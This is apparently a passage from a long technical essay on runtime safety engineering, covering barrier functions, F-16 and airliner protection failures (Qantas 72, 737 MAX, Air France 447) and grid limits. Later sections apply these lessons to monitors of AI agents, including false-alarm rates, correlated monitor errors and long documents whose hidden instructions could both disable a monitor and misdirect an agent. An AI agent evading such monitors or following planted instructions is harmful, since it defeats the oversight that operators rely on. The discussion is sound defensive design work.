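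Such a monitor would also need a nuisance budget. If it wrongly stopped 1 action in 100 and a typical task took 200 actions, only about 13 per cent of tasks would finish without a false stop, and users would soon turn it off. For 95 per cent of tasks to run uninterrupted, the monitor could wrongly stop only about 1 action in 3,900. Developers could measure what users tolerate much as the Air Force did, by letting people watch an agent work and recording when they step in.

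A narrower forecast, also modelled on the F-16, may be more reliable. The monitor could ignore the agent's plans and check only whether a known recovery would still work after the next action. If the agent is about to delete files, the monitor checks that a backup exists and that restoring it takes less time than the business can wait. This requires a model of the backup system, which engineers can test repeatedly. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, still need an interlock.

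## Writing the limit as an invariant set: control barrier functions

The F-16's recovery system acts at the last moment when its manoeuvre would still clear the ground. To write limits like this in general, control theorists work out the set of states from which the system can still avoid harm, then design the controller so that the system never leaves that set.

A hypothetical car illustrates the method. It is 50 metres from a wall, driving towards it at 20 metres a second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres a second every second (5 m/s²).

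### Why a fixed line is not enough

Suppose the rule is that the car must stay at least 10 metres from the wall. At 50 metres, it can hold its speed for another two seconds without breaking the rule. By then it needs 40 metres to stop but has only 10, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 17 metres a second.

A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where a is its strongest braking. For this car that is v²/10. To stop 10 metres short of the wall, it has to start braking fully 50 metres away, where it is now. If it waits any longer, it will be unable to avoid breaking the rule, even though it has not broken it yet.

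*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates these two conditions. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the rule now. The safe set contains only the states from which the controller can keep satisfying it. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit the wall, but it is not in the safe set. The safe set therefore depends on the brakes and the controller as well as the wall. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel.

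If the rule is simply not to hit the wall, the invented car is safe as long as its distance d is at least its stopping distance. Its margin is

h = d − v²/10

which is 50 − 40 = 10 metres. The safe set is every combination of distance and speed for which h is at least 0.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. If x(t) is the state at time t, this means that whenever h(x(0)) ≥ 0, h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every later t. Invariance depends on both the system and its controller. For example, a set that is invariant for a car whose driver brakes in time may not be invariant if the driver never brakes.

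In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found a test for invariance that looks only at the edge of the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give it in this form, for a smooth h whose slope is not zero at the edge:

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

The margin must not be shrinking when it is zero. This is enough to keep the system in the set because the system can leave only by crossing the edge.

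For the car, braking at a rate b changes the margin at

dh/dt = v × (b/5 − 1)

because the distance shrinks by v each second while the stopping distance shrinks by v × b/5. At the edge, Nagumo's condition therefore requires b to be 5, which is full braking. Until then the driver may do anything, so a controller that followed only this condition would work exactly like a trip.

### The barrier condition

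Some earlier work on barrier functions required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. This is safe but much stricter than necessary. A car a kilometre from the wall would have to brake fully as soon as it moved, because any lighter braking would let the margin shrink.

The condition now in common use comes from Ames and his co-authors. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. In its simplest form the condition is

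dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Solving it gives h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. With γ at 1 per second, the car's 10-metre margin may be no less than 3.7 metres after one second and 1.4 metres after two.

A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state in the set, the machine has at least one command that satisfies the condition. The car's h qualifies because full braking holds the margin constant. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues also gives a converse. If a set is closed and bounded, its edge meets the slope condition, and some controller can keep the system inside, then the function that defines the set is a control barrier function. The condition therefore doesn't exclude any safe set of this kind.

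Putting the car's figures into the condition gives the least braking it allows:

b ≥ 5 × (1 − γh/v) = 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s²

### The safety filter

A safety filter receives the command that the driver or main controller wants, and finds the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition. Written as an optimization, it is

choose u to minimise (u − u_wanted)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s². If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. When a car can steer as well as brake, many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the driver's. For machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. According to the 2016 paper, walking robots and scale-model cars have run controllers of this form 200 to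 1,000 times a second.

Ames and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The controller had a target speed of 22 metres a second, which it could miss with a penalty, and a hard constraint to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The simulated car reached its target speed and then slowed to match the car ahead without breaking the constraint. But it accelerated and braked harder than passengers find comfortable, because nothing in the problem limited the force on the wheels. The team had to derive new barrier functions that included the braking limit, as v²/10 does for the invented car. One was simple and cautious, and the other was more complicated and closer to the true limit.

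The choice of γ decides how early the filter steps in.

| γ (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to brake a car held at 20 m/s | Least braking at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | None |
| 10 | 42 m | None |
| Trip | 40 m | None |

As γ grows, the filter acts later and brakes harder, approaching a trip that does nothing until 40 metres and then brakes fully. A low γ makes the braking gentler but interferes with drivers who would have braked by themselves, the nuisance problem that the F-16's designers faced. That interference shrinks as γ rises, but a high γ leaves little room for anything the equations omit, such as a delay in the brakes. At γ = 10 the filter first acts with 2 metres of margin, so if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car covers 6 metres first and can no longer stop before the wall.

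The filter also changes commands without regard to their purpose. Suppose a robot has to reach a point behind a long wall and its controller always steers straight for the target. The robot drives up to the wall and stops, because at each instant the smallest safe change to the command leaves it stationary. If someone pushes it sideways, it returns to the same spot. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes such traps. The robot stays safe but never reaches the target, so a planner above the filter has to find a way around the wall.

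### Run-time assurance

The filter works the same way whether the driver is careful, reckless or unconscious. Run-time assurance applies this idea more broadly, using a simple, verified controller to correct or replace the commands of an unverified one. Hobbs and colleagues describe two main designs. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches the system to a backup controller when necessary. In the other design, a filter adjusts commands continuously, as with a barrier function.

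The F-16's automatic recovery is a run-time assurance system whose main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The computer recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

For AI, the main attraction of this approach is that it makes verification easier. According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when the main controller changes. The AI monitors described earlier lack this advantage. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should not replace having some confidence in the main controller. This seems wise, since a controller that constantly pushes against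 the limit always depends on every assumption behind it.

Engineers still need a function h, but they rarely have a formula for it when the system is more complicated than a car and a wall. They can instead compute h from a backup manoeuvre. The computer simulates the manoeuvre from the present state, and h is the smallest margin along the way, provided the manoeuvre ends somewhere known to be safe. In the car example, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the simulated car stops 10 metres from the wall, so h is 10, as before.

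Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put this method on a modified F-16 with a human pilot in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The filter, which they call Guardrails, avoided the optimization and mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from one to the other. With mixing, the computer doesn't have to calculate how h responds to each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

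The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. They flew toward a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a floor of 18,700 feet and a boundary on the map, sometimes two or three at once, and pulled for more than the permitted 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, and Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because control kept passing between pilot and backup. The filter also started to act rather far above the floor.

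Fourteen successes are encouraging but are weak evidence of how often the system would fail. A system that failed 1 test in 10 would still pass all 14 nearly a quarter of the time. Singletary also runs a company that develops such technology. The tests do show that the method can run on a full-size jet against someone trying to defeat it, which earlier simulations could not establish.

### What the proof assumes

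In the flights, the measured load on the aircraft also exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, although the filter's commands never did. To keep the design simple, the team had limited the command and modeled the aircraft's response to it as a plain lag with no overshoot. The real aircraft does overshoot, so the proof, though correct for the model's equations, did not fully apply to it.

The same thing can happen to the car on a larger scale. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car now needs 67 metres to stop and has 50. The filter still computes a margin of 10 metres and commands braking at 2.5 m/s². Even if the driver now braked as hard as the road allowed, the car would hit the wall at 10 metres a second.

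The machine must also be strong enough to do whatever the condition requires. This is easy to get wrong when the engineer starts from an obvious quantity such as the distance to the wall, because the brakes affect distance only by changing speed. The 2019 survey describes exponential control barrier functions, which handle this indirect effect by also constraining the second rate of change. Applied to plain distance, with both of the method's rate constants at 1 per second, such a filter would let the car hold 20 metres a second until 40 metres from the wall. The required braking would then rise from zero to 7.4 m/s² a second later, but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². The mathematics is sound for a car with unlimited brakes, but nothing in the formula shows that this car cannot brake that hard.

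Finally, the filter needs the true state. If the speedometer shows 16 metres a second when the car is doing 20, the filter computes a stopping distance of 25.6 metres and a margin of 24.4. The condition then reads

b ≥ 5 × (1 − 24.4/16) = −2.6 m/s²

A negative braking figure means the car may accelerate, by up to 2.6 m/s². If the driver did so, the real margin of 10 metres would be gone in about a third of a second. A trip given the same false reading would brake fully at 25.6 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 12 metres a second. The filter and the trip both fail because the reading is false, and no choice of γ would correct that. Aircraft sensors have given false readings of this sort, with serious consequences.

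### Repairs and their costs

The barrier condition tolerates some disturbance. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative, so −γh becomes positive and the condition requires h to rise until the system is back inside. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the equations of motion. This tolerance helps only if the machine has control force in reserve. Once the car's margin is negative, the condition requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, which the car can't produce.

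The usual repair is to plan for the worst error that the engineer thinks possible. Suppose the speedometer may be wrong by 4 metres a second in either direction, so the filter adds 4 to every reading. When the speedometer shows 16 and the car is doing 20, the filter now uses 20 and applies the correct 2.5 m/s². But when the speedometer correctly shows 20, the filter uses 24, gets a margin of −7.6 metres, and brakes fully although the car is in no danger yet. On the approach to the wall, it starts braking at 82 metres instead of 60. The filter also protects only against errors of up to 4 metres a second, so an error of 6 would defeat it.

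Some disturbances have no upper bound, such as gusts of wind that are very rarely enormous. For these, engineers can require that the probability of staying safe remains above a chosen level. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car on a slippery road. The system keeps updating its estimate of the road's grip and chooses commands so that the expected probability of staying in the lane over a set period remains above the user's threshold. This guarantee holds on average and depends on a good estimate of the grip.

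Reachability analysis instead computes the safe set directly. It works backwards from the states that break the rule to find every earlier state from which the worst disturbance would lead to a violation despite the controller's best commands. The remaining states form the viability kernel, which leaves out no state that the controller could have kept safe. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. The simplified F-16 model has eight variables and would need 10 million billion. For this reason, Singletary and colleagues used a backup manoeuvre and accepted a smaller safe set that the aircraft could compute in flight.

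### Barrier functions as certificates

In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann lists barrier functions among the certificates that can show a system meets its specification. A certificate is useful because checking it takes far less work than finding it. Finding the car's h required the formula for stopping distance, but checking it takes one line, because full braking makes dh/dt zero, which is at least −γh everywhere in the safe set.

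The programme aims to apply this to systems for which nobody could write h by hand, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. An AI would search for h, which might itself be a trained neural network, and a small trusted program would check it. The AI would not need to be trustworthy, because the checker would reject a bad function. But the checker must cover every state in the set, because a function that passes at a million sampled states could still fail between two of them.

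As machines take over the search and the proof, the result still depends on the specification and the assumptions, which people have to read with care. The certificate for the invented car still passes its check when the road is wet. The thesis therefore also includes run-time monitoring, which compares sensor readings with the mathematical model's predictions. This would catch the car's faulty speedometer, because a car travelling at 16 metres a second cannot get 20 metres closer to the wall in one second.

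An AI system would need three things before anyone could give it a certificate like this: a state that someone can measure, dynamics that describe how its actions change that state, and a safe set. Suppose an AI agent rents cloud computers on a budget of £1,000. It has spent £550, and ending the contracts it has already signed would cost another £300. A rule against spending more than £1,000 seems to leave it £450. But the £300 works like the stopping distance, so the real margin is

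h = 1,000 − 550 − 300 = £150

A filter would refuse a new contract that commits the agent to £200, although the money spent so far would still be well below the limit. The state here is two figures from the billing system, the dynamics are the provider's published prices, and the budget's owner has defined the safe set. If the provider can raise its cancellation fees, the margin is wrong, just as the car's is on a wet road.

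Most proposals for using language models to control machines keep them out of this inner calculation. Du and Chan (2026) survey such systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and recommend that the model act as a slow supervisor, setting targets every few seconds or minutes while a fast, certified controller handles the physics in milliseconds. They treat the model's faults as problems that control engineers already know: a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message, and a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a disturbance of limited size.

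The last of these is doubtful. The analysis works if large errors are rare at some known rate, but Du and Chan assume that rate instead of deriving it. They call the resulting stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal proofs as the field's main open problem.

How much this matters probably depends on what the language model is allowed to set. If it chooses the car's target speed, even an absurd choice is harmless because the filter will still stop the car before the wall. If it gives the filter the wall's position, the filter won't correct a mistake. With the wall placed 20 metres too far away, the filter would compute a margin of 30 metres and let the car accelerate. In Wang and colleagues' system, the language model turns the driver's instructions into the safe set, and the certificate then enforces whatever the model wrote. They report that the model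 can use driving data to correct mistakes in later rounds, but only in simulation, where the earlier mistakes can't injure anyone.

An agent that writes to a company's customers has none of the three things. Manipulation, as described earlier, has no agreed measure or boundary, and nobody has equations for what people do after reading a message. Some researchers avoid modelling the outside world by treating the language model's internal activity as the state and building barrier functions on that. This state is easy to read because it is all numbers in a computer, but someone still has to show which of those numbers correspond to harm.

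## Checking the measurement: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The car with the faulty speedometer hit the wall because its safety filter computed a margin that did not exist. A false reading can also trigger a protection when nothing is wrong, and if the protection is strong, it becomes the hazard. False angle-of-attack readings have caused this on two types of airliner.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for nearly two seconds this had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of these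 people were seriously injured. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

Two minutes earlier, unit 1 of the aircraft's three air data units had started to fail. These units send the flight computers measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, each as a value with a label. Unit 1 probably began to label values of one quantity as another. Most of its angle-of-attack readings stayed correct, at about 2 degrees, but some jumped briefly to 50.6 degrees, and the unit marked these as valid. Investigators never found what triggered the fault.

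With three sensors, a computer can use the middle value, so that one wrong reading makes almost no difference. The A330's computers did this for most quantities but not for angle of attack, because one angle-of-attack sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even though the left sensor is correct. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1 and sensor 2, one from each side, and filtered it by three rules.

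1. If sensor 1 or sensor 2 differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers used the last good average for the next 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how fast it could change.

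Airbus included the third rule because 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. The rule did not protect against two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus simulations reproduced the recorded movement with the following sequence.

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
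| Less than 1 second, first spike over | About 2° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds, second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds, second spike over | About 2° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The gradual fall in the last row came from a limit on how fast the angle could change. The limit was meant to block sudden false jumps, but it also slowed the return to the true value once a false one had got in.

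Two functions responded to the 26 degrees. High angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose down, and a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6 degrees. The total was close to the most they could command together. Above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, and the first function would have stopped operating. With the true angle at 2.3 degrees, a spike of 58 degrees would therefore have done less harm than the actual spike of 50.6 degrees.

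Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again and lost 400 feet. The system's self-checks detected a problem but wrongly recorded it as faults in the flight computers, and the data unit sending the spikes stayed connected. Each flight computer does its calculations twice, in two channels that read the data at slightly different moments, so the channels disagreed whenever a spike got through. On the advice of maintenance staff, the crew switched off one of the flight computers, which made no difference.

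### Why the safety analysis missed it

Airbus had introduced the weakness while fixing another. It first used the algorithm it had certified for the smaller A320. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, adding the 1.2-second memory.

The safety assessment of the new algorithm listed the danger of a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was a simultaneous failure of two data units, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown 28 million hours with one such pitch-down. One event is too few to give a reliable rate, but it is about 36 times the calculated maximum for that many hours. The calculation may well have been right for the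 cause it covered.

The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the problem by examining every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially during changes between modes. It doubted that the automated analysis tools of the time would have helped, since they worked from lists of known equipment failures. A verifier of the sort that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would not need such a list, but someone would still have had to specify the property to be proved, namely that a single data unit could never cause a pitch-down.

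Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any data unit that showed this kind of fault. On 27 December another Qantas A330 had the same failure. Its crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is only weak evidence for the procedure, because in 2006 the unit that later failed on flight 72 had sent spikes for 30 minutes without affecting the flight path. Airbus later rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second memory and reject any unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping.

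### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Albright (2019), a pilot, writes that the MAX's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing relied on MCAS to avoid certifying a new type of aircraft or requiring extra pilot training. Near a stall, the engines made the control column easier to pull, whereas pilots should feel more resistance there. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column heavier. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

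MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. It moved the stabiliser by an amount that depended mainly on speed. Unlike Airbus's normal law, it did not enforce a maximum angle of attack, and a pilot who kept pulling could still stall the aircraft.

The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed, moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and needed both a high angle of attack and a high load factor. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the load-factor condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight, so without the load-factor condition it had no independent check on that sensor.

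On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing 181 passengers and eight crew. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, describes a faulty sensor that read about 21 degrees too high and had already caused similar trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. Whenever MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released them. This happened more than 20 times.

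Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within three seconds, and did not examine repeated activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that these assumptions were incorrect and did not fit Boeing's classification of the hazard as "major". The classification mattered because certification rules require greater reliability where a failure would be more severe. A major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, which a single sensor might achieve. A catastrophic failure may happen only about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

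Boeing had limited each activation but not the total. Suppose a pilot winds back 1.5 degrees after each activation of 2.5 degrees. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser 1 degree further nose down, so four cycles move it 4 degrees, although no single activation exceeded the limit. MCAS also reset itself, which process engineers do not normally allow a trip to do.

The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on board. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who blamed repeated nose-down commands that MCAS gave because of false angle-of-attack data. The crew had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They therefore switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again.

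The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed parts of the Ethiopian account. It found that the sensor had lost its vane after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. It also noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. The disagreement matters for judging the crew's training and the sensor's maker, but it does little to defend MCAS, because an aircraft should survive a single fault such as a bird strike.

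Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot counteract it by pulling on the column alone.

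The first change would have blocked MCAS on both flights. The other two limit the harm if the comparison fails, for instance because ice has frozen both sensors at the same angle.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of how modern aircraft fail. They say no accident has come from software that failed to meet its specification, and that the errors lie in the requirements and hazard analysis. Qantas 72 also fits this pattern, because the software did what Airbus had specified. By their count, guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers only three of the eight steps of critical-system engineering, leaving out hazard analysis and the validation of requirements.

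### Air France 447

Switching a protection off when its data look wrong has also contributed to a fatal accident. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals that blocked its airspeed probes. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed. It rejected the inconsistent data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, a mode that lacks some protections, including the one against excessive angles of attack.

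According to the French investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012), the crew then destabilised the flight path with their control inputs and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In normal law, pulling back on the stick would not have stalled it.

The system had announced the change, and one of the pilots said aloud that they were in alternate law. Announcing a degraded mode is therefore not enough if the crew cannot work out what to do differently. The probes recovered within about a minute, but the protection stayed off for the rest of the flight.

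A validity check also silenced the stall warning. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilots lowered the nose, the correct response, the measured airspeed rose and the warning started again.

The angle-of-attack sensors had not iced up, so the computers might have kept a cruder limit based on them. At cruising speed, however, the angle at which the wing stalls depends on the Mach number, which comes from the same probes as the airspeed.

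### Acting on doubtful data or dropping the protection

| | Qantas 72 | 737 MAX before the redesign | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Three, two of them averaged | One of the two fitted | Three, all exposed to the same ice |
| Response to a doubtful reading | Use the last good value, then accept the next one | None | Drop the protection |
| Authority | 10° of elevator for about 2 seconds | 2.5° of stabiliser at a time, with no limit on repeats | None after the change of mode |
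| Crew's override | None until the command ended | Trim switches, or switches that disconnect the motor | Full control by hand |
| Deaths | 0 | 346 in two crashes | 228 |

The MAX's pilots had more ways to override the system than the Qantas captain did, yet both MAX aircraft crashed. The main difference seems to be how far each system could move the controls in total. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the A330's fault could have caused anything worse. The first command was already close to the largest possible, and after two pitch-downs the computers switched to alternate law, which left only the 6-degree function. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection also required two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit after one second. MCAS could activate soon after take-off, once the flaps were up, and the pilots had to keep correcting it while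 other alarms were sounding.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an airliner approaches a stall once in a million flight hours, and that each of its angle-of-attack sensors reads falsely high 10 times in a million hours, with each fault lasting one two-hour flight. A protection that uses one sensor will act 11 times in a million hours. Ten of those will be false alarms, even with a good sensor, because real approaches to a stall are so rare.

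If two sensors must agree, false activations almost disappear, because both sensors would have to fail on the same flight, which would happen by chance about once in 5 billion hours. But the protection is off whenever either sensor is faulty, which is on 1 flight in 25,000. If faults and stalls are unrelated, the protection will be off in only 1 in 25,000 real approaches to a stall.

Air France 447 shows why that last assumption is dangerous. The ice that disrupted the airspeed readings also caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving a surprised crew flying by hand at high altitude. Suppose a sensor fault makes a stall 1,000 times more likely during the flight in which it occurs. About 1 in 26 real approaches to a stall would then happen without protection. Dropping the protection adds little risk when the loss of data is unrelated to the danger, but much more when the same event causes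 both.

Engineers can soften the dilemma in four ways.

Voting needs at least three sensors to identify a faulty one, because two can only show that they disagree. It fails when most of the sensors share a fault, as on the A340 test flight. Using different kinds of sensors makes a shared fault less likely, which is why removing the load-factor condition from MCAS made it more dangerous.

**Plausibility checks** compare a reading with what is physically possible. On Qantas 72, the measured angle of attack appeared to rise by 48 degrees between samples 40 milliseconds apart, which no airliner can do. The ATSB mentions that limits on how fast each sensor's value may change, or comparisons with the aircraft's pitch, might have caught the spikes. Each kind of check finds only some faults. A limit on the rate of change would have missed the Lion Air sensor, which was wrong by a steady amount. A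 check can also reject true readings in extreme situations, as the 60-knot rule did.

Capping a protection system's authority limits the effect of a false reading. The cap has to cover the total effect of repeated activations and leave a person able to counteract that effect. A cap also weakens the protection when the reading is true, so the engineer has to know how much authority a real emergency needs.

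**Declared degraded modes** tell the operator which protections have gone and what to do about it. The Qantas crew received so many messages that they could not use them, and the one that mattered, a fault in unit 1's air data, did not appear in time. After the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, switching MCAS off became a reasonable choice partly because the aircraft flies almost normally without it. If a degraded mode takes away something operators rely on every day, they need to practice using it beforehand.

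### An AI monitor as a sensor

A monitor that classifies an AI agent's behaviour as safe or dangerous is also a sensor, and its designer faces the same questions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. The monitor would look good in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, but in use about 99 in 100 of its alarms would be false.

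If the monitor's only response is to cut off the agent's access, it will mostly interrupt harmless work. A second monitor would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Requiring both to agree would leave about one false alarm in 10,000 actions, so nearly half of the alarms would be real, but the share of harmful actions that got through would rise from 5 to about 10 per cent. The designer can avoid part of this trade-off by suspending the agent when both monitors raise an alarm and, when only one does, holding the action until someone checks it, since a hold is easy to undo.

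Independence is the difficult part, since similar models may be wrong at the same time, like the two sensors on the right of the A340's fuselage. A plain program that reads the database's own log differs more from the monitor than a similar model would, and it can also check whether the monitor's output is plausible. If the monitor classifies an agent's session as read-only while the log shows deleted records, one of them is wrong, and the program can detect this without judging the agent's intentions.

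The monitor may also get stuck, as the gauge at Buncefield did. A developer can test for this during normal operation by occasionally inserting a known harmful action, in a form that cannot take effect, and checking that the alarm sounds. This test shows only that the monitor still catches that sort of action.

Automatic corrections need a limit on repeats. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a security update as sabotage and restores the old version. An engineer reinstalls the update, and the monitor removes it again. Like MCAS, the monitor treats each human correction as a new event. A simple rule is to allow one automatic reversal per incident and then leave the decision to a person.

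Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that designers compensate for a component they cannot fully assure by adding a guard that performs "strongly assured runtime checking". They wrote in December 2024 that, of the corporate and national AI frameworks they had examined, only guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme mentioned guards or diversity. The others relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to the fox guarding the henhouse. An AI monitor is better because it is at least separate from the model. But it is a learned system whose workings nobody can fully check, so it doesn't meet their standard for a guard. This is a good reason to limit its authority and to use ordinary software to block the few actions that must never happen.

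Finally, the designer must decide what happens when the monitor returns no result, for example because a document is too long for it to process. Letting the agent continue is the choice made in the Air France case. That would be acceptable if such failures were random, but very long or garbled documents may be more likely than others to contain hidden instructions, so the same document could both disable the monitor and misdirect the agent. An action that the monitor cannot check should therefore wait, even if the agent is allowed to continue its other work.

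## Checking what the protective action does to the wider system: electricity grids

A protective action can meet its specification and still harm whatever is connected to the machine it protects. This happens easily in an electricity grid because a trip that disconnects one power line shifts that line's load onto neighbouring lines almost at once.

### Grid operating limits

Grid operators have to keep frequency, voltage and the load on each line within limits at the same time.

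A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Generators turn in step to produce current at 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the power stations supply, and rises when they draw less. Deviations are normally a few hundredths of a hertz. To keep them small, operators run some power stations below full output so that these stations can make up a sudden loss of supply. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) puts the cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at over £3 billion a year.

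Voltage has an upper and a lower limit, which can differ between neighbouring grids. On 400-kilovolt networks, the upper limit is 420 kilovolts in Portugal and 435 in Spain, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Each line also has a rating, which in some places now changes with the air temperature.

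NERC (2018), which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, revised its definition of a system operating limit to combine equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits, which keep the generators turning in step. The definition applies before and after a contingency, the unexpected loss of a line, generator or other element. According to ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), it took effect on 1 April 2024.

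### The N−1 rule

Limits on a grid's state after a contingency lead to the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to stay within its limits after losing any one of them.

This is why the two 1,000-megawatt lines described earlier can securely carry only 1,000 megawatts together. At 1,200 megawatts, each line would carry 600, well within its rating, but losing one would leave the other 20 per cent above its rating. Like the car going too fast to stop before the wall, the grid would still be within its limits, but one ordinary event would push it past them.

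With n equal lines that share the flow evenly, the secure transfer is

(n − 1) × rating of one line

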